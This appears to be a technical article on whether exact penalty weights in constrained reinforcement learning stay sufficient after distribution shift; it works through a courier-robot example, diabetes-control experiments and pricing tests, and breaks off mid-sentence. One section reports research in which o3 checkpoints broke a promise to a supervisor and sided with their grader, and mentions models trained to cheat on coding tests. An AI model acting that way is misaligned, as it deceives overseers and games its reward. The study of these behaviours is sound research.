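# Whether an exact penalty weight stays exact after distribution shift

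## Exact penalty weights and the threshold they must exceed

A penalty method turns a constrained optimisation problem into an unconstrained one by subtracting from each solution's score an amount that grows with how far it violates the constraint. In many versions, the best-scoring solution only approaches the constrained solution as the penalty grows without limit. With an exact penalty, the best-scoring solutions are precisely the best solutions that obey the constraint once the penalty weight, the amount subtracted per unit of violation, exceeds a finite threshold. The idea goes back to Eremin (1967), in *The method of “penalties” in convex programming*, submitted in May 1966, and to Zangwill (1967), in *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions*, who showed that a concave problem with constraints reduces to one unconstrained maximisation or, at most, a finite sequence of them. A historical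 review by Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, names the older "big-M" method of linear programming as the apparent precursor but leaves open whether it actually motivated the idea.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, has adopted exact penalties to impose safety limits. The threshold that the penalty weight must exceed is the largest amount of reward the agent can gain per unit of violation, so it depends on the environment and on what the agent can do there. A designer who tunes a weight in training learns at most that it exceeds the threshold for the training environment.

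### The constrained problem and its penalised form

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities that govern which state follows each action, and a reward for every step. A policy selects the actions, perhaps at random, and the aim is to find the policy with the greatest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ below 1 usually shrinks rewards that arrive later. A CMDP attaches a cost to each step as well, and caps the expected total cost. The cap is the constraint budget, d. If R(π) stands for the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem reads:

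maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The cap applies to an average over runs, and a single run may cost far more than d without breaking it.

Such a limit is often easier to write down than a reward function that would produce the same behaviour, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives this as one reason for using CMDPs. The alternative is to include the cost in the reward, weighted by some coefficient. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out that no straightforward relation links that coefficient to the cost the resulting policy incurs, so tuning it can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

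An exact penalty sits between these two approaches. It keeps the budget but replaces the prohibition with a charge. The violation of a policy is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the budget, max{0, C(π) − d}, and the penalised objective is

P(π) = R(π) − κ · max{0, C(π) − d},

where κ is the penalty weight. Cost within the budget is free. Because the charge falls on expected cost above the budget, a designer cannot in general rewrite it as a fixed reward for each step, as Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, showed for a wide class of goals that includes constrained problems. A weight is exact if every policy that maximises P also solves the constrained problem.

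Suppose a courier robot crosses a site on each trip. The safe route earns a reward of 6 and has a cost of 0, while a shortcut through a restricted zone earns 10 and has a cost of 1. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is p. The cost budget is 0.1, so the robot may enter the zone on at most one trip in ten on average. The best permitted behaviour is p = 0.1, with an expected reward of 6.4.

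### The threshold

How heavy must the charge be? The answer depends on what the agent could earn if the designer relaxed the limit. Let v(u) be the best reward attainable when the budget is d + u instead of d:

v(u) = max{R(π) : C(π) ≤ d + u}.

This is the perturbation function. Its value at zero, v(0), is the reward of the constrained optimum, and v(u) − v(0) is what a loosening of size u is worth. The exactness threshold is the highest price per unit that any loosening is worth:

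κ* = the supremum, over all u > 0, of [v(u) − v(0)] / u.

The supremum is the largest value of the ratio, or the value it approaches from below if it has no largest value. If some policy meets the budget and the maxima exist, then every weight above κ* is exact, and at every weight below κ* all the penalised optima break the constraint.

Suppose first that κ > κ*, and take any policy that exceeds the budget by some u > 0. Its reward is at most v(u), which is at most v(0) + κ* · u by the definition of the threshold. Subtracting the penalty κ · u leaves a penalised score of at most v(0) − (κ − κ*) · u, which is less than v(0). A constrained optimum incurs no penalty and scores exactly v(0), so no policy that exceeds the budget can maximise P. Among policies within the budget, P equals the reward, so its maximisers are the constrained optima.

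If κ is below κ*, some loosening u > 0 raises v by more than κ · u. The policy that earns v(u) exceeds the budget by at most u, so its penalty is at most κ · u and it still scores more than v(0) on P. No policy within the budget can score more than v(0), so any policy that maximises P must exceed the budget.

The argument does not rely on convexity or on any property specific to Markov decision processes. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, states that, for minimisation problems in general, a finite exact weight exists if and only if the improvement over the constrained optimum, divided by the violation, has a finite upper bound across all points that break the constraint. The threshold is the least such bound, or zero if no violation brings any gain. At κ = κ*, as Dolgopolik notes, the constrained optima still maximise the penalised objective,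 but policies that break the constraint may tie with them.

For the courier, loosening the constraint by u lets the robot raise its shortcut probability by u, so v(u) = 6.4 + 4u until u reaches 0.9. At that point the robot takes the shortcut on every trip, so further loosening does not raise v. The ratio [v(u) − v(0)]/u equals 4 up to u = 0.9 and declines afterwards, so κ* = 4. Penalised scores at three weights are as follows.

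| Penalty weight κ | Score at p = 0 | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 1 | Best shortcut probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | any value from 0.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

At κ = 5 the robot satisfies the constraint and earns 6.4. The margin, defined as the weight minus the threshold, is 1. Raising the weight to 500 would change neither the behaviour nor the reward. At any weight below 4, the best policy is to take the shortcut every time, for an expected cost ten times the budget. The best shortcut probability jumps from 0.1 at a weight of 4.01 to 1 at 3.99, so even a slightly deficient weight produces the full violation. The change is this abrupt because the example is built from straight lines. In general, the only guarantee is that a heavier weight never increases the violation or the reward of the penalised optimum.

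The penalty can be exact because it has a corner at the edge of the budget, where its slope jumps from zero to κ. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (Zhou and Lange, 2018) contrasts this with the classical method, which squares the violation and recovers the constrained solution only in the limit of an infinite weight. If the courier's penalty were 5 times the square of its violation, its best shortcut probability would be 0.5, and at 100 times the square it would still be 0.12. As the violation shrinks, the squared penalty shrinks faster than the gain from the shortcut, so a small enough violation always leaves the courier better off. However, according to Burke, the lack of a derivative at the corner can prevent fast convergence close to the solution, and this has kept the use of exact penalties in algorithms controversial.

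### Thresholds and Lagrange multipliers

Most of the literature on constrained learning works with a different price, the Lagrange multiplier. The difference lies in how it treats unspent budget. Under a price λ, the agent pays λ for each unit of cost above the budget and receives a credit of λ for each unit below it. The number λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier if no policy, after these payments, does better than v(0):

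R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d) ≤ v(0) for every policy π.

The constrained optimum then maximises reward minus λ times cost. In terms of the perturbation function, this means v(u) ≤ v(0) + λ · u for every u, positive or negative. For positive u, λ must be at least the gain per unit from any loosening, so λ ≥ κ*. For negative u, λ must be no larger than the loss per unit from any tightening. A penalty weight has to satisfy only the requirement on loosening, so a designer may set it as high as desired, whereas a multiplier that is too high makes the agent leave some of its budget unused.

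In the courier example, the only multiplier is 4. With a linear penalty of 4, the safe route is worth 6 and the shortcut is worth 10 − 4 = 6 (leaving out the constant credit for the budget), so every mixture ties, including the forbidden ones. With a linear penalty of 5, the robot never takes the shortcut and earns 6 instead of 6.4. With 3.9, it always takes the shortcut. No linear penalty makes p = 0.1 the only optimum, but a penalty weight of 5 on the excess does.

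This difficulty is general. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) illustrates it with a two-state process. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right and earn +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constraint reward. An agent that starts on the right earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the constraint reward must not be negative on average. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5 on average, while the only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint earns 0.25. The multiplier is 1, so moving and staying on the left both have a combined reward of exactly zero, and a learner that sees only the combined reward cannot tell that 2/3 is the right probability. The post concludes that the constrained optimum of a CMDP maximises the combined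 reward, but that in general many policies that do not solve the original problem maximise it too.

Even so, the smallest multiplier equals the threshold κ* when v is concave, meaning that each further loosening of the budget is worth no more than the one before. The ratio [v(u) − v(0)]/u is then largest for the smallest loosenings, so κ* is the slope of v just to the right of zero. The slope just to the left is at least as steep, and every number between the two is a multiplier. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses this fact in a proof about a constraint on statistical confidence. If the courier's budget were 1 instead of 0.1, v would rise with slope 4 up to u = 0 and stay flat beyond it. Any λ from 0 to 4 would be a multiplier, but the exactness threshold would be 0, because a robot that already takes the shortcut on every trip gains nothing from more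 budget.

Textbook results state the threshold in terms of the multiplier. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, for a concave objective with a convex constraint, any κ strictly above the multiplier is exact. Their proof has the same structure as the one above, with the multiplier in place of κ*. Burke shows that, for convex problems, the penalised and constrained solutions coincide once the weight exceeds the size of the smallest multiplier. When the penalty adds up the violations of several constraints under a common weight, Zhou and Lange require that weight to exceed the largest of the individual multipliers.

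Paternain and colleagues showed that v is concave for CMDPs if the agent may randomise, even though expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these shares. The set of shares that policies can produce is convex, so for any two policies there is another whose shares are a weighted average of theirs. In each state, it chooses actions in proportion to the averaged shares. If one policy is optimal for a loosening u₁ and another for u₂, the averaged policy has the average of their rewards and costs, so it satisfies the constraint at the average loosening. The best reward there is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, as concavity requires.

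The penalty weight must be higher if the courier cannot randomise and has to commit to one route for good. Only p = 0 and p = 1 remain, so v(u) stays at 6 until the loosening reaches 0.9, where it jumps to 10. The slope at zero is 0, yet κ* is 4/0.9, or about 4.44. No multiplier exists, because any positive multiplier raises the safe route's value above v(0) = 6, and a multiplier of zero leaves the shortcut at 10. The penalty can still be exact, but it needs a higher weight than before. A weight of 4.2 is enough for a courier that can mix routes, but a courier that cannot will always take the shortcut, which is worth 10 − 0.9 × 4.2 = 6.22 after the penalty, compared with 6 for the safe route.

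Practical agents fall between these cases, because a neural network with finitely many parameters represents only some policies. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap between the constrained optimum and the best bound obtainable from Lagrange multipliers becomes small when the network can approximate every policy closely. This result gives more assurance about the solution's value than about the threshold, because the ratio in κ* divides a gain by the amount of loosening. When that amount is very small, even a minor irregularity in v can make the ratio much larger.

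### When a finite threshold exists

Nothing so far guarantees that κ* is finite. The condition that does is calmness, which requires that the gain from loosening the constraint have a bounded rate. In the notation used here, a problem is calm at an optimum π* if there is a number α such that

R(π) ≤ R(π*) + α · u

for every policy π near π* and every loosening u that would permit it. Burke (1991), in *Calmness and Exact Penalization*, proved that this is equivalent to exactness in the local sense: the problem is calm at π* with constant α if and only if π* is the best policy in its neighbourhood under a penalty of weight α. The constant and the neighbourhood are the same on both sides. Earlier work by the mathematician Frank Clarke had established that calmness implies some finite exact weight, without identifying it with the constant in the definition.

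The equivalence holds because the smallest loosening that permits a policy π is π's own violation. Substituting this violation for u in the calmness inequality shows that π does no better than π* once it is penalized by α per unit of violation. The threshold κ* plays the same role as α, but for comparisons with all policies rather than only nearby ones. In a convex problem this distinction disappears because every local optimum is also global.

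Calmness can fail in very simple problems. Consider maximising a number x subject to x² ≤ 0, which permits only x = 0. Loosening the limit to u allows x = √u, so the gain per unit is 1/√u, which grows without bound as u shrinks. Whatever the weight κ, the penalised objective x − κx² has its maximum at x = 1/(2κ), which breaks the constraint. Burke found that, under mild conditions, calmness holds on a dense set of perturbations, so some arbitrarily small change to the limit restores it. The threshold may still be large, and is 50 when the limit is 0.0001 instead of 0.

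For convex problems, Slater's condition requires some policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. The gap between that cost and the budget is the slack, ξ. Dolgopolik explains that Slater's condition ensures that a multiplier exists, and therefore a finite exact weight. The example with x² ≤ 0 has no slack, so it fails the condition.

A CMDP with finitely many states and actions does not need even this assumption. As Milosevic and colleagues recall, it can be written as a linear programme over occupation measures. The optimal value of a linear programme is a piecewise linear function of its constraint limits, so the perturbation function consists of finitely many straight segments, none of them vertical. Its slope just to the right of zero is therefore finite whenever some policy meets the budget.

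## When the threshold matters after deployment

The exactness guarantee applies to policies that maximise the penalised objective. Whether it still holds in a new environment matters only if something there still maximises that objective. Often nothing does, because many learned controllers are neural networks whose parameters stop changing when training ends. From then on, the penalty weight plays no part in selecting actions.

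The courier robot's penalty weight is 5, its threshold in training was 4, and it learned to take the shortcut on one trip in ten. Suppose that after deployment the shortcut earns 12 instead of 10. The threshold, which is the gain per unit of violation, rises to 6, so a weight of 5 is no longer exact. A robot that recomputes its best policy now takes the shortcut on every trip, which scores 12 − 5 × 0.9 = 7.5, compared with 6.6 for the best permitted mixture. A robot with a frozen policy still takes it on one trip in ten and stays within budget.

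Now suppose the shortcut still earns 10 but each crossing of the restricted zone costs 2 instead of 1. The threshold falls to 2, well below the penalty weight, and a robot that re-optimises halves its use of the shortcut. The frozen robot uses the shortcut as often as before and incurs twice the permitted cost.

| Change after deployment | New threshold | Expected cost if the courier re-optimises at weight 5 | Expected cost if its policy is frozen |
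|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut earns 12 instead of 10 | 6 | 1 (over budget) | 0.1 (within budget) |
| Each crossing costs 2 instead of 1 | 2 | 0.1 (within budget) | 0.2 (over budget) |

Whether a frozen policy violates the constraint is therefore no evidence of whether the penalty weight is large enough.

### Agents that go on optimising

A controller that re-plans maximises an objective that includes the penalty weight. In model predictive control (MPC), for example, the controller solves a short-horizon optimisation problem from its current state at every step. Once its model of the environment reflects the shift, its next plan is optimal for the old weight under the new conditions. If that weight is now below the threshold, the controller can start violating the constraint with that plan.

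A more accurate model gives no protection here. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make the related point in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that if the reward model used in planning is systematically biased, a better model of the environment's dynamics can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A controller whose model does not capture the change at all keeps planning for the old environment, so with respect to the threshold it resembles a frozen policy.

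Further training also maximises the old objective in the new environment, but gradually, and only over behaviour that the agent tries. Work on language models gives an idea of the pace. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when a behaviour occurs in a fraction f of a model's sampled answers and scores A above the average (after normalisation), each batch of training raises the logarithm of its relative weight by about

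c · f · A,

where c is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand samples thus gains a hundredth as much per batch as an equally profitable one that occurs once in ten. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds the limiting case: a trait that goes along with reward spreads during training, but if no sampled action displays it, it cannot spread at all.

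Both results concern rewards for single answers, whereas an exact penalty applies to expected cost above the budget. The same reasoning carries over once the agent has used up its budget. Any behaviour that then adds more than κ in reward per unit of extra cost raises the penalised objective, so training should favour it. An agent can therefore comply for a long time under a weight that is too low, only because it has not yet found such a behaviour. If a developer trains a stronger model from scratch on the same reward recipe, that model may try things its predecessor never did, and the old weight must then be high enough to deter those too.

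### Frozen policies

A frozen policy can break a constraint because what it learned in training does not suit the new environment, which has nothing to do with the weight. The best-known examples come from research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still got through the levels skilfully but no longer went for the coin.

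In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent failed when only the episode length changed, even though its reward was correct throughout. The agent collects apples and shields, but shields are worth collecting only while monsters are around. An agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely experienced the time after the monsters were gone. In 200-step episodes, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. A penalty weight is part of the reward specification, so even a weight that is exact in both environments cannot prevent this kind of failure.

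However, a network's behaviour can change even when its parameters are fixed. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network to improve at a new task using only its own history of actions, rewards and costs, which it receives as input. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent on reward minus a multiplier times the violation in each episode, which is the penalised objective with one penalty per episode. In two of their three groups of tasks, goals and obstacles lay mostly near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in testing. The agent's rewards rose and its costs fell from episode to episode, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget.

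A common hypothesis is that such a network has learned to run a reinforcement learning algorithm internally. If that is right, the agent re-optimises after deployment without any parameter changes, and the multiplier from training may be too small for a new task. Moeini and colleagues' exactness theorem requires the multiplier to be at least as large as the problem's largest Lagrange multiplier, which can be larger for a new task. Their tests varied the budget rather than the multiplier, so the agent's margin on the new tasks is unknown.

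### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

The most direct evidence on frozen policies under a safety limit comes from simulated diabetes care. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulator in which an agent recommends insulin doses and meals every five minutes. It covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump. Patients differ in how they absorb food and respond to insulin, and the agent cannot observe these traits directly.

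They trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms with a cost limit of 100. Each policy learned on a single patient, and the training patients were one child, one adolescent and one adult for each type of diabetes. They then froze the policies and ran them on other patients. Their main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also tested a run-time filter, which checks each recommendation before it takes effect. The table gives time in range without the filter and, for unseen patients, the percentage points that the filter added.

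| Algorithm | Training patients (%) | Unseen patients (%) | Filter gain, type 1 | Filter gain, type 2 with pump | Filter gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
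| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points of time in range on unseen patients, or about two to three hours a day. Kwon, Lamp and Feng use a time in range above 80% and a clinical risk index below 5 as examples of safe control. All seven algorithms met both levels with their training patients and neither with unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, already controlled its training patients badly.

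The filter forecasts a patient's glucose for each candidate dose and meal, using a learned model that adapts to the patient's recent readings. It lowers the probability of candidates whose forecast is too low or too high, and it calls for carbohydrates if glucose drops below 60 mg/dL. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised time in range to 95% with CPO and 93% with PPO-Lag, above what either had achieved across its training patients. It did little for PCPO, since it can only reweight the policy's existing options. In patients without a pump, it made glucose more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, probably because rescue meals cause sudden rises.

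Forecasting seems to matter. A simpler filter with fixed glucose limits cut PPO-Lag's rate of low-glucose events in type 1 patients from 13.3% to 3.5%, but raised its rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. The forecasting filter cut low-glucose events to 4.0% and left high-glucose events almost unchanged, at 2.4%. Its benefit depends on patients following the advice. When they followed three-quarters of the recommendations, the average gain across all types of diabetes was 1.3 to 5.3 points, depending on the algorithm, but it reached 9.2 points when they followed all of them.

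These experiments show that satisfying a constraint in training does not ensure safety on new patients, but they do not test the exactness threshold. No agent re-optimised for the unseen patients, so the best penalised policy for them is unknown. The algorithms also shared no fixed penalty weight, since five adjust a multiplier during training and the other three use none. The results are in clinical measures, which correlate with the simulator's cost but do not show whether expected cost exceeded 100.

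The simulator's reward makes a threshold failure an unlikely explanation. An agent earns reward mainly by lowering the patient's predicted clinical risk, and the same risk function makes up most of the cost. Endangering a patient therefore tends to reduce reward too, so an optimising agent has little to gain from breaking the limit.

### Frozen models that pursue reward

An intermediate case is a model whose parameters are frozen but which has learned to pursue reward as such. In each new situation, it works out what would score well and does that. If it represents the penalised objective accurately, it re-optimises that objective without further training, so the threshold matters again.

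In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3, a language model trained with reinforcement learning, for reward-seeking. They define this as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because a model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is a high score act alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

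To test whether changing a model's beliefs changes its behaviour, they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding habit while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite habit. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learned only that the grader rewards a habit might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

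The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for three coding habits over 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their preferences between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on some task sets and weak or mixed on others.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding habits. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87% of the time,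 so the large effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the first model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its unmodified version. The second shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for its unmodified version.

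This is good evidence that a model with frozen parameters can act on its estimate of the reward. The documents changed which behaviour the grader favoured but not by how much, so the experiment cannot show whether the model weighs a gain against a penalty or would respect an exactness threshold. A direct test would describe penalties of several sizes and check whether violations stop once the penalty exceeds the gain. It would also have to measure the model's estimate of the penalty weight, since a frozen model can respond only to that estimate.

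The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also does not distinguish between a model that values reward for itself and one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. No penalty weight would restrain the second kind of model once its graders could no longer affect what it cares about. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

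### Testing whether the weight is too small

When a deployed agent exceeds its budget, re-optimising its policy in the new environment, starting with the old penalty weight, can show whether the weight is too low. If this removes the violation, the weight was adequate and the deployed policy had generalised badly. Re-optimising is safest in a simulator, because a weight that is too low may cause more violation before anyone corrects it.

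If the violation persists, the next step is to raise the weight and re-optimise again. If the violation then disappears, the old weight was too small. For example, when the courier's shortcut earns 12, re-optimising at a weight of 5 gives an expected cost of 1, and at a weight of 10 it gives 0.1, so the threshold lies between 5 and 10. A small increase may not reveal that the weight was too small, since at 5.5 the courier would still take the shortcut on every trip. Doubling the weight several times avoids this problem.

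A heavier weight never raises the reward or the violation of a true optimum. If either clearly rises when the weight is increased, the learner has not found the optimum, and the comparison is better evidence about the training than about the weight.

Existing experiments come close to this test but do not perform it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a simple growth equation predicted how changes to the reward would suppress misbehaviour in further training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) multiplied the predicted cost of a frozen policy's actions by fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and used the result to make costly actions less likely. On training tasks, larger multipliers lowered the reward and usually lowered the share of episodes that went over budget. However, this method reweights an existing policy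 and does not optimise a new one.

In one set of unseen tasks from the same work, a simulated robot called Ant has to keep to a hidden speed limit. Compared with no multiplier, a multiplier that adapted to observed costs reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the mean cost rose. The constraint studied here limits expected cost, so the test should compare mean cost with the budget rather than only count the episodes that exceed it.

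If the agent still violates the constraint at very large penalty weights, the cause is something other than too small a weight. The constraint may be infeasible in the new environment. Training an agent to minimise cost alone, ignoring reward, helps to check this. If the lowest cost it can reach is still above the budget, a heavier penalty is unlikely to help. The cost signal may also be wrong, so that the agent keeps the recorded cost within budget while the real cost, measured independently, exceeds it. The method that Kwon, Moeini and colleagues used has a weakness of this kind, because it predicts only the immediate cost of an action and misses any later cost.

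The remaining possibility is that the learner missed a good policy. To show this, it is enough to find one policy, even one written by hand, that stays within budget and has a higher penalised score than the learned one. If the violation instead keeps shrinking as the weight grows but never reaches zero, the problem may have no finite threshold, as in the earlier example with x² ≤ 0.

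## How changed dynamics, tasks and capabilities move the threshold

For a courier robot that re-optimises, a penalty weight of 5 is only 1 above the training threshold of 4. Changes to the rewards and costs of its routes can raise the threshold to 5 or more, and so can a new option that the robot learns to use.

### Shifts that use up the margin

Suppose a flood forces detours on the safe route and cuts its reward from 6 to 4. The shortcut still earns 10, so the gain from taking it, and therefore the threshold, is now 10 − 4 = 6. The best permitted plan, which takes the shortcut on one trip in ten, scores 4.6. Taking the shortcut on every trip earns 10 minus a penalty of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, which leaves 5.5. The best shortcut probability therefore rises from 0.1 to 1.

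A new task can also raise the threshold by making the shortcut more valuable. If the robot also has to deliver parcels beyond the zone and the shortcut's reward rises to 13, the threshold becomes 7. A new ability can raise the threshold even when the site and the task stay the same. If a better planner finds another way through the zone that earns 16 at a cost of 1, the threshold becomes 10. That route was there during training too, so the threshold was 4 only for a robot that could not find it.

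The penalty also depends on how the robot's sensors record cost. If a sensor misses half the entries into the zone, each trip through it adds only 0.5 to the recorded cost on average. The gain of 4 is then 8 per unit of recorded cost, so a weight of 5 is too low. Raising the weight above 8 would bring the recorded cost back to 0.1, but the robot would then enter the zone on one trip in five, twice the rate the designer meant to allow.

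Even changing the units of reward moves the threshold. Doubling all rewards doesn't change how the robot ranks unpenalised plans, but it doubles the threshold to 8. The table compares the options at a weight of 5. In the sensor's row, "within budget" refers to the recorded cost.

| Change | Threshold | Score of the best plan within budget | Score of entering the zone on every trip | Best share of trips through the zone |
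|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Flood cuts the safe route's reward to 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Shortcut's reward rises to 13 | 7 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 1 |
| New way through the zone earns 16 | 10 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 1 |
| Sensor misses half the entries | 8 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 1 |
| All rewards double | 8 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 1 |

In general, multiplying all rewards by a factor multiplies the threshold by that factor, while multiplying all costs and the budget by a factor divides the threshold by it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) addresses the corresponding problem for Lagrange multipliers with a method that is invariant to the relative numerical scales of reward and cost. Rescaling would not correct for the flood, because the flood changed the value of one route relative to the other.

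Tasks that look alike can need very different weights. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon and colleagues chose a fixed multiplier for each environment by taking, among the tested values that did not clearly reduce the reward, the one with the fewest episodes over budget. This rule selected 0.3 for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant, both simulated robots. The difference suggests that a designer should not expect a weight to carry over from one robot to another, although these multipliers are not exactness thresholds because they only reweighted the actions of a frozen policy.

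### The pricing test for a new option

Which new abilities are dangerous for a given weight? Linear programming offers a quick test. A linear programme chooses how much of each activity to carry out so as to maximise total reward, when each activity uses fixed amounts of limited resources. At the optimum, each resource has a shadow price, which is the extra reward that a little more of it would bring. A new activity with reward r, which uses an amount aᵢ of each resource i with shadow price yᵢ, can improve the plan only if

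r > y₁a₁ + y₂a₂ + … ,

that is, only if it earns more than the resources it uses are worth in the current plan. Jensen and Bard, in *Sensitivity Analysis*, call this check "pricing out" the new activity.

The test works because of two properties of shadow prices. At these prices, no existing activity earns more than the resources it uses are worth, and the total value of the available resources equals the reward of the optimal plan. If the new activity also earns no more than its resources are worth, then no plan that includes it can earn more than that total, which the current plan already earns.

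The lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis* illustrate the test with a firm that makes four types of computer chip. The firm has limited silicon wafers and limited hours for etching, lamination and testing. Its best monthly plan earns $145,000. The shadow prices are $5 per wafer, $100 per hour of lamination and $50 per hour of testing, while etching time has a price of zero because some is left over. A batch of a new chip would need 100 wafers and ten hours of each process. At these prices, those resources are worth 500 + 0 + 1,000 + 500 = $2,000. The batch would earn a profit of $2,110, which is more than the resources are worth, so the firm should make the new chip. The new best plan includes five batches of it and earns $145,550.

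The courier has two limited resources, trips and cost, with 0.1 units of cost available per trip. The shadow price is 6 for a trip and 4 for a unit of cost. These prices satisfy the two properties. The safe route's reward is 6, the price of a trip, and the shortcut's reward is 6 + 4 = 10, the price of a trip plus one unit of cost. The resources available per trip are worth 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4, which equals the reward of the best permitted plan. A new option with reward r and cost c can therefore improve the constrained plan only if r > 6 + 4c. At a cost of 1, its reward must be more than 10.

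We can then check whether the penalty weight is still high enough by treating violation as one more activity. Each unit of violation adds one unit of budget and reduces reward by κ, so violation is worthwhile only if the shadow price of cost exceeds κ. A new option that earns 10.5 at a cost of 1 would replace the shortcut in the optimal plan and raise the shadow price to 4.5, but a weight of 5 would still be exact. If the option's reward exceeded 11, the shadow price would exceed 5 and violation would become worthwhile.

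For any new option whose cost c is above the budget, the break-even reward at a weight of 5 is 6 + 5c. It is 8.5 for an option with a cost of 0.5 and 16 for one with a cost of 2. The way through the zone with a cost of 1 earned 16, well above its break-even reward of 11.

The same arithmetic applies to options the robot already has but does not use. As Jensen and Bard show, if an unused activity needs δ less of a resource, it becomes more attractive by δ times that resource's shadow price. Suppose the courier also knows a muddy track through the zone that earns 9 at a cost of 1. In training it has no reason to take the track, since the trip and the cost are together worth 10. Now suppose the sensor works everywhere except on the track, where it misses half the entries. The track's recorded cost is then 0.5, so its break-even reward at a weight of 5 falls to 8.5, and the robot takes the track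 on every trip. A designer who checked only the routes the trained robot used would miss this change.

### Actions and policies as activities

The pricing test still applies when a robot moves through many states and has no ready-made list of routes with fixed rewards and costs. It applies because a CMDP with finitely many states and actions can be written as a linear programme over occupation measures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result to Altman (1999) and identifies the Lagrange multiplier with the shadow price of the constraint.

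The activities in this programme are pairs of a state s and an action a, each with a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). The level of an activity, ρ(s, a), is the discounted expected number of times that the agent takes that action in that state. The levels must keep total cost within the budget and also agree with the dynamics. For every state s′,

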